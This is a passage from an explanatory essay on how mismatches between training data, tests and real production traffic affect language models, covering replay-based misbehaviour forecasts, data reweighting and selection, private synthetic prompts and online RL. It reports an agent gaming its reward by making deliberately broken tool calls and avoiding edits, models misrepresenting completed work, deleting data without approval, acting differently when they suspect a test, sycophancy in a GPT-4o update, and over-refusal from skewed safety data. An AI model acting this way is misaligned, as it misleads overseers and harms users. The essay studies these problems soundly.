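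GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar models in the same product, released a few months apart, so their users probably asked for much the same things. The decomposition therefore doesn't show that changes in users' requests are generally unimportant. The conversation factor also includes the effect of earlier replies, since GPT-5.4 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. That effect seems to have been small here too, but it might be larger between less similar models.

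Even with the same model, misbehaviour rates varied from week to week. In the typical category, they varied more during one model's release than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so changes in the requests may not be the only cause. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

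### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public data could replace it. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final answers to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

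Two-year-old conversations from a different population therefore gave rough but useful estimates. These estimates were still clearly worse, which is further evidence that the choice of conversations matters once the difference is large enough.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. The correlation between WildChat's rates and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11. They report errors about 37 times larger in six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. A few extreme cases probably dominate that figure, since the average error across all the misalignment categories was only 3.6.

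This looks like a coverage problem. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The sample contains few long tasks with tools, where a model might lie about what a tool returned.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the grader used to detect deception. In the original study, hiding it raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

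WildChat may be better for ranking models than for estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge answers from several developers' models. For 11 of these models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both might reflect general quality. If so, a developer could rank models without a representative sample, but would still need one to estimate how often users will see a failure.

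### Replaying the work of coding agents

Agent sessions are much harder to replay. A coding agent's next action depends on files, services and tool outputs that may have changed since the original session. The developer also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex. They gave the imitating model four kinds of help:

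- the original session, so that it can return the same result if the agent makes the same tool call
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no help. When the imitating model had all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

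An AI judge might miss differences that affect the agent. Better evidence comes from GPT-5.4 replaying its own sessions, where its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in the original sessions. But this test could include only sessions with the full state of the code available, so the result may not hold for work that is harder to reconstruct.

OpenAI has used this method for later models. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 in the simulation. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use. The agreement is encouraging, but some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test did not depend only on the older model's traffic.

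### Whether models mistake a replay for a test

A test can have the right mix of topics and still look nothing like real use. If a model notices this and behaves differently, the results won't show how it behaves in production. To measure this problem, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether each conversation came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of ordinary tests. Based on its reasoning, it seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

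Replays of agents' work are less convincing as real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed signs of treating the task as a test in 9.6% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced those sessions, so differences between models may explain some of the gap.

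OpenAI used the replay as evidence that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed signs of suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. Suspicion that the models revealed in their reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

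A model can suspect that it is being tested even when the replay is realistic. A reply to a forum post announcing the research points out that tool errors and unexpected file changes, which also happen in real use, can make a model suspect a test.

### Requests that a replay cannot contain

A replay shows how the new model handles requests that people sent to the old one. It can reveal a new failure on a familiar request, as with calculator hacking, but it can't include requests that people will send only because the new model can do more.

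Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of its answers to existing kinds of request. After release, a new kind of request grows to 5% of traffic, and the model misbehaves in 2% of its answers to it. The overall rate is then 0.195%, nearly double the forecast. Replaying more of the old conversations wouldn't reveal this increase. Usage can change quickly, as the growth of Codex showed. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

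The replay also stops after one answer, while real users respond to what the new model wrote. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but it could help with a model that people use very differently.

Replaying conversations can miss very rare failures, because the sample may not contain any. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Developers still need tests that deliberately look for these failures.

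A developer can learn a little about new uses by giving some customers early access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly 200 partners gave feedback on real uses before the model's release. But the partners a developer chooses probably differ from the people who start using the model later.

### Checks since the original study

OpenAI called the method experimental in the GPT-5.5 card and acknowledged that some estimates were significantly biased. By GPT-5.6 the replay seemed more accurate. When GPT-5.5 answered its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment. These figures measure only the error from the replay environment, since the conversations were the same.

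The forecasts themselves have had less scrutiny. OpenAI said it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened in production because it had changed its software so much after publishing them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the move from difficult prompts to real traffic, but noted that changes in method made many of the card's measurements incompatible with earlier ones. A developer that keeps improving its replay software also needs to keep the old version running long enough to check that version's forecasts.

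There seems to be no independent replication yet. Anyone can replay WildChat, but only OpenAI can compare the results with ChatGPT's production traffic. Another developer could run the whole test on its own logs. Williams and colleagues have encouraged other labs to at least measure how well public conversations predict their models' behaviour.

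## Correcting the mismatch, and what each correction costs

The easiest way to correct a mismatch is to reweight the existing training data, which changes how much each example counts. A developer can also select or collect different examples, generate prompts that resemble private traffic, or train on what users do with the released model. These methods can fill gaps that reweighting can't, but they take more work, and some create new mismatches.

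### Reweighting existing examples

Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by its importance weight. In the three-request example, the weights are 0.625 for short questions, 1.67 for editing and 10 for tool tasks. The three request types then count toward the average gradient in the same proportions as they occur in production.

The cost is a loss of precision. Suppose each example provides an independent measurement with variance σ². A weighted average of them has variance σ² Σw² / (Σw)², while a plain average of n measurements has variance σ²/n. Setting these equal and solving for n gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would be just as precise:

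effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

With 10,000 examples, of which 8,000 are short questions, 1,800 are editing requests and 200 are tool tasks:

- Σw = 8,000 × 0.625 + 1,800 × 1.67 + 200 × 10 = 10,000
- Σw² = 8,000 × 0.625² + 1,800 × 1.67² + 200 × 10² ≈ 28,125
- effective sample size = 10,000² / 28,125 ≈ 3,560

The 200 tool tasks contribute 71% of Σw², so most of the loss in effective sample size comes from weighting these few examples so heavily. A developer can reduce the loss by capping the weights, as Ackermann and colleagues did for reward models. A cap of 5 would raise the effective sample size to about 6,170 but would reduce the tool tasks' share of the total weight from 20% to 11%.

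If the data contain no tool tasks, there are no examples of them to weight more heavily, and the effective sample size doesn't reflect this gap. If the data were 80% short questions and 20% editing requests, it would be about 8,390. That looks much better than 3,560, even though the data would contain no examples of a fifth of production requests.

#### Why weights can stop mattering

Another problem with large neural networks is that importance weights can lose their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018) showed this with image classifiers in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect.

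Weights matter when a model has to accept errors on some examples to do better on others. A network that can fit every training example doesn't face this choice. In these experiments, removing examples from one class had a lasting effect. Weighting also had a lasting effect when combined with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, but the strength of that effect depended on both the weights and the size of the penalty, which makes it hard to get the intended correction.

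This probably matters less for ordinary fine-tuning. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes over the data to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. They also usually train assistants for only a few passes, and most prompts have many acceptable answers, so the loss rarely gets close to zero. Weights are most likely to fail when a developer makes many passes over a small dataset.

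There is also a theoretical argument against weighting. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023) proved that if some setting of the model's parameters describes the right answers exactly, no method beats ordinary unweighted training by more than a constant factor. The excess error is roughly proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where I_S and I_T measure how much information the training and production inputs carry about each parameter. The error is therefore large when production depends on parameters about which the training data carry little information, and weighting can't add that information.

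If no setting of the parameters is exactly right, as with the straight-line reward model, weighting can be the better choice. Ge and colleagues think large models come close enough to having an exactly right setting for their result to be relevant. But their main theorem assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which isn't generally true of neural networks, and a briefly trained model may not reach its best setting. Kimura and Hino cite later work in which weights still affect networks trained for a limited number of steps.

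Discarding examples avoids the problem of fading weights but wastes data. To match production proportions with only 200 tool tasks, the developer would have to cut the dataset from 10,000 examples to 1,000.

### Collecting and selecting examples

The developer could match production while keeping 10,000 examples by replacing 3,000 short questions with 1,200 new editing requests and 1,800 new tool tasks. A small sample of production requests is enough to set these rough targets, and the developer can then spend the labelling budget on the missing examples. But tool tasks are usually the most expensive kind to collect, since someone has to provide the files and working tools as well as a good answer.

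If a large pool of examples already exists, an algorithm can pick the ones that most resemble production. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, developed a method called DSIR:

1. List the words and pairs of adjacent words in each text, and assign each one to one of 10,000 buckets using a hash function, which always sends the same word to the same bucket.
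2. Calculate each bucket's share of the total in the target sample and in the pool.
3. For each text in the pool, multiply together the ratios of target share to pool share for all its words and pairs. The result is its estimated importance weight.
4. Draw the required number of texts without replacement, with probabilities proportional to these weights.

If "spreadsheet" makes up 0.2% of the target and 0.05% of the pool, each occurrence multiplies a text's weight by 4. Drawing at random in step 4, instead of taking the texts with the highest weights, keeps some variety. The method selected 100 million documents in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine.

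Xie and colleagues used DSIR to choose extra pretraining text for RoBERTa, then fine-tuned it on eight classification tasks. The model averaged 83.8 with DSIR, 83.5 with text that experts had chosen, and 82.6 with random text. Text chosen for the wrong task lowered scores by more than these gains, with an average drop of 6% for the worst pairing of text and task.

DSIR would need some changes to work well on prompts. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that DSIR's published score favours short documents, because each extra word tends to lower a typical document's weight. Xie and colleagues' experiments used passages of equal length, but prompts range from a few words to many pages. A developer who ignored this could remove requests with long pasted documents, which were already scarce in the training data. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios, instead of adding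 them, reduces the bias.

#### Selecting fine-tuning data

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested nine selection methods on pools of up to 5.8 million fine-tuning examples. Most did worse than drawing examples at random, evenly across sources. The best method, RDS+, represents each example by a weighted average of a language model's internal states. It then cycles through the target examples, selecting the most similar unused example in the pool for each, until the dataset is full.

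The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B after training on 939,000 examples from one of these pools. Arena-Hard is the set of 500 difficult chat prompts.

| Selection | General chat | Questions in many languages | Reading comprehension | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced by source | 72.4 | 68.8 | 87.4 | 74.7 |
| RDS+, targeting examples like those in the tests | 80.2 | 72.1 | 90.2 | 76.1 |
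| RDS+, targeting Arena-Hard | 84.5 | 49.4 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

Targeting Arena-Hard produced the best chat model but badly damaged the other two skills. A developer who took a target sample from a chat product and then sold the model for document work could make the same mistake. The damage also depends on the pool. In an older pool, targeting Arena-Hard did almost as well as targeting the tests.

Ivison and colleagues also tried WildChat as the target sample in the older pool. The average score was 47.8, hardly better than the 47.5 for balanced random selection, and the general chat score was lower. Real conversations therefore aren't automatically a good target, although these benchmark scores don't rule out an improvement for people like WildChat's users.

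More recent results are also mixed. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, selected 500 to 10,000 examples for each of five tasks. Targeted selection often beat random selection when few examples were selected, but random selection frequently caught up as the number grew. The most reliable way to predict loss on the target examples was to compare how each candidate and each target example would change the model's parameters. This takes a lot of computation across the whole pool, and lower loss didn't always lead to better answers.

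That weakens the case for methods judged only on loss. For example, *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports lower loss than random selection when a small target sample guides the choice. It reports a slight gain even when the whole pool already came from the target. Selection also takes compute, and Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ was worth the extra compute only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more.

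### Synthetic prompts from private traffic

Production prompts may best match the requests a model meets in use, but they contain private information, and training on them normally means showing some of them to labelers. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, found that six large US developers all appeared to train on users' chats by default as of May 2025. Most let users opt out, but some did not.

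Removing names and addresses doesn't solve the problem. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined about 12,000 public chatbot prompts from a dataset that its creators had already tried to clean. They still found at least a thousand pieces of sensitive text. Their alternative is to generate new prompts that have the same overall distribution as the real ones:

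1. Fine-tune a language model on real prompts, limiting how much each prompt can change the model and adding random noise to every update.
2. Generate a million synthetic prompts with this model and group them into 1,000 clusters.
3. Assign each real prompt to the nearest cluster, count the prompts in each, and add random noise to the counts.
4. Draw synthetic prompts from each cluster in proportion to its noisy count.

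The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one prompt can affect the result. If D and D′ are datasets that differ by one prompt, M is the whole procedure and S is any set of possible results, then:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The main experiment used an ε of 5.98, so including a prompt could make a result up to about 395 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. This worst-case guarantee is loose, but in tests by Yu and colleagues, models trained without the noise could leak memorised prompts and models trained with it did not. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so it is weaker for someone who sent hundreds.

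To measure the trade-off, they trained LLaMA 7B on 180,000 prompts of each kind, with GPT-3.5 Turbo writing the answers. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on prompts from FLAN, a collection of academic tasks.

| Training prompts | Privacy limit (ε) | Wins against the FLAN model |
|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot prompts | None | 68.9% |
| Synthetic, resampled to match real prompts | 5.98 | 67.8% |
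| Synthetic, resampled to match real prompts | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, without resampling | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Real prompts and answers, with noisy training | 5.94 | 60.7% |

Privacy lowered performance by only about one point at the looser setting and three at the stricter one. The resampling step raised performance by about five points and increased the privacy budget, ε, only from 5.94 to 5.98.

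The first row is also a cleaner test of prompt mismatch than OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with FLAN, because the same model wrote all the answers and the datasets were the same size. The difference therefore comes mainly from the prompts. However, the test prompts came from the same source as the real training prompts, which is the most favourable case for matching.

This method is probably least accurate for rare requests. The average cluster contained 180 real prompts, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10, so a typical count was off by about 6%. A cluster with five real prompts could easily come out as zero or fifteen. Hiding individual contributions makes this kind of error unavoidable. The experiments also used only English prompts, without the answers or files that accompanied them, so it isn't clear how well the method would reproduce long conversations or agent tasks.

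### Training on live use

A developer can avoid reconstructing production by training on it directly. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

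0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor releases a new version, collects users' reactions and begins the next update within about two hours, so the training data come from nearly the same model as the one being trained. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes, accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, and nearly all the benefit came from showing fewer bad suggestions.

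Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but not the programmer. Training on live use removes that source of mismatch. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens from real sessions. In a comparative test with users, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

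These are modest gains, and the method also gave the model new ways to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed editing rates falling and changed the reward. A company with less monitoring might have released a model that did less work but scored better on the company's own metric.

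In both cases, the model affected which examples produced a useful training signal. Broken calls disappeared from the data, and edits the model avoided never received a score. Tab has a milder form of this problem, since users can't accept suggestions it doesn't make. If Tab stops making suggestions in an unfamiliar programming language, its data will contain little evidence that later versions have improved.

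#### Who gives feedback

Cursor can infer feedback from ordinary actions, so it gets some from almost everyone who uses the feature. A chat product often relies on thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks, and most answers probably receive neither, so a small group that rates often can set the standard for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of users prefer candid answers and rate 1% of the answers they get, while 10% prefer flattering answers and rate 10%. If everyone receives the same number of answers, just over half of the ratings come from the users who prefer flattery.

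If the developer knows how often each group of users gives ratings, it can weight the ratings to correct for the differences, though this reduces the effective sample size. It can also ask randomly chosen users for their opinion, though some will ignore the question. Neither approach helps if a rating measures the wrong thing. Even representative users might give a thumbs-up to advice that pleases them now but harms them later.

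#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that these changes together seemed to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought that user feedback had probably amplified the problem because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

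The tests before release did not stop the update. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the results of its other automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial wasn't much of an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward.

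This is fairly good evidence that production feedback can push a model in the wrong direction, and that a trial based on similar feedback can miss the problem. It is weak evidence that the raters were unrepresentative, because OpenAI didn't publish who they were or how their preferences differed from other users'. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That is a problem with what the ratings measured, and it could have occurred even if every user had rated every answer.

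OpenAI also did not isolate the effect of the ratings, which would have required training the same update without them and comparing the results. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI suspected that each may have contributed.

#### When the model changes what people ask

A released model also influences the requests its developer later collects. OpenAI said people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. The sycophantic version was available for only a few days, so it can't have caused much of that change. But the change made sycophancy more dangerous, and an estimate of the risk based on older data would have been too low.

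Feedback loops can also hide demand. Suppose that after each training round, a quarter of the users whose requests failed stop sending that kind of request. With the failure rates in the three-request example, tool tasks would fall from 20% of production requests to about 13% after six rounds. A developer who matches the latest traffic would cut the share of tool tasks in the training data, even though just as many people still wanted help with them. To notice this, the developer would have to keep older samples, follow what users do after a failure, or ask people what they have stopped trying to do.

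### What the training data should match

Even with a perfect record of production requests, developers disagree about whether fine-tuning data should match them. Some would match them as closely as possible, some would spread the data widely so that the model generalises, and some would include extra examples of rare requests where a mistake could be severe.

#### Matching production

The best argument for matching is that it directs limited training resources to what users need. Yu and colleagues' comparison with FLAN supports this for chat prompts. In pretraining, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that choosing documents to match a set of benchmarks performed as well as a strong existing filter while using about half the computation.

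The same study found that larger models needed less selective data. At 10²⁰ computing operations, keeping only the closest 3% of the documents worked best, while at 10²³ the predicted best was about 30%. Matching therefore seems most useful for a small model, a small budget, or a narrow product whose users don't change much.

Matching the training data to the requests isn't always best, even when the developer knows the distribution of requests exactly. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that an efficient learner can master some logical functions from examples drawn from a different distribution but not from the distribution it will be tested on. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021) found that a mismatch could help or hurt a simpler kind of model that classified handwritten digits. Neither result indicates which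 mismatch would help an assistant.

#### Spreading the data

The case for spreading training examples widely is strongest when a developer can't predict who will use the model or what they will ask. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested a popular alternative, choosing the examples that are hardest for a model. On three multiple-choice datasets, random selection often did as well or better. The more a selected set differed from the full dataset, the less accurate the model tended to be, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

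On these datasets, this result supports matching as much as spreading, because the test questions came from the same source as the full dataset, so a selection that resembled the full dataset also resembled the test. Pandia and colleagues' other experiment is more relevant. They divided the varied Tülu 3 mixture into clusters and took one example from each, which beat random selection when they kept only a small part of the data. But like reweighting, their method can't add examples that the pool lacks.

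A simple calculation shows that the two goals conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that all kinds of request are equally hard to learn, that examples of one kind don't help with another, and that the error rate on each kind is inversely proportional to n, its number of examples. If q is each kind's share of production requests, the total production error is proportional to Σ q/n. Adding one example of a kind reduces its term by about q/n², and the best split makes this reduction equal for every kind. The number of examples of each kind should therefore be proportional to √q.

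In the three-request example, allocating data in proportion to the square root of each type's production share gives 42% short questions, 32% editing requests and 26% tool tasks, compared with 50%, 30% and 20% in production. Common requests still get the most data, but rare ones get more than their production share because each additional example of them teaches the model more. The developer could then use importance weights to restore the production proportions in the loss, which would reduce the effective sample size only slightly, from 10,000 to about 9,670. The square root is only a rough guide, because real requests differ in difficulty and training on one type can help with another.

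#### Over-sampling rare, severe requests

Neither approach weights failures by severity. A poor birthday poem and poor advice to someone in a medical emergency each count as one error. If a dangerous kind of request makes up 1 in 100,000 production messages, a perfectly matched dataset of 10,000 examples has only about a 10% chance of containing such a request.

The same calculation can include the severity of a failure, s, by making the number of examples proportional to √(q·s). A kind of request that makes up 0.1% of production, with failures 100 times as severe as others, would then get about 24% of the training data. A real assistant probably needs less, because it can learn about danger from related requests, but the example shows why production frequency alone is a poor guide to safety training.

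The main drawback is that the model may start to treat harmless requests as dangerous. Suppose a phrase is ten times as common in dangerous requests as in ordinary ones. In production, where 0.1% of requests are dangerous, a request containing the phrase has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. In a dataset where 24% of requests are dangerous, that chance is 76%. A model trained on that dataset could learn to refuse far too many harmless requests. Including many harmless requests that look dangerous would make the phrase less misleading.

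Over-sampling is therefore most useful when failures are serious or irreversible, the developer can recognise them in advance, and experts agree on the right response. Anthropic's success with ethical advice suggests that the examples needn't all copy the dangerous situation.
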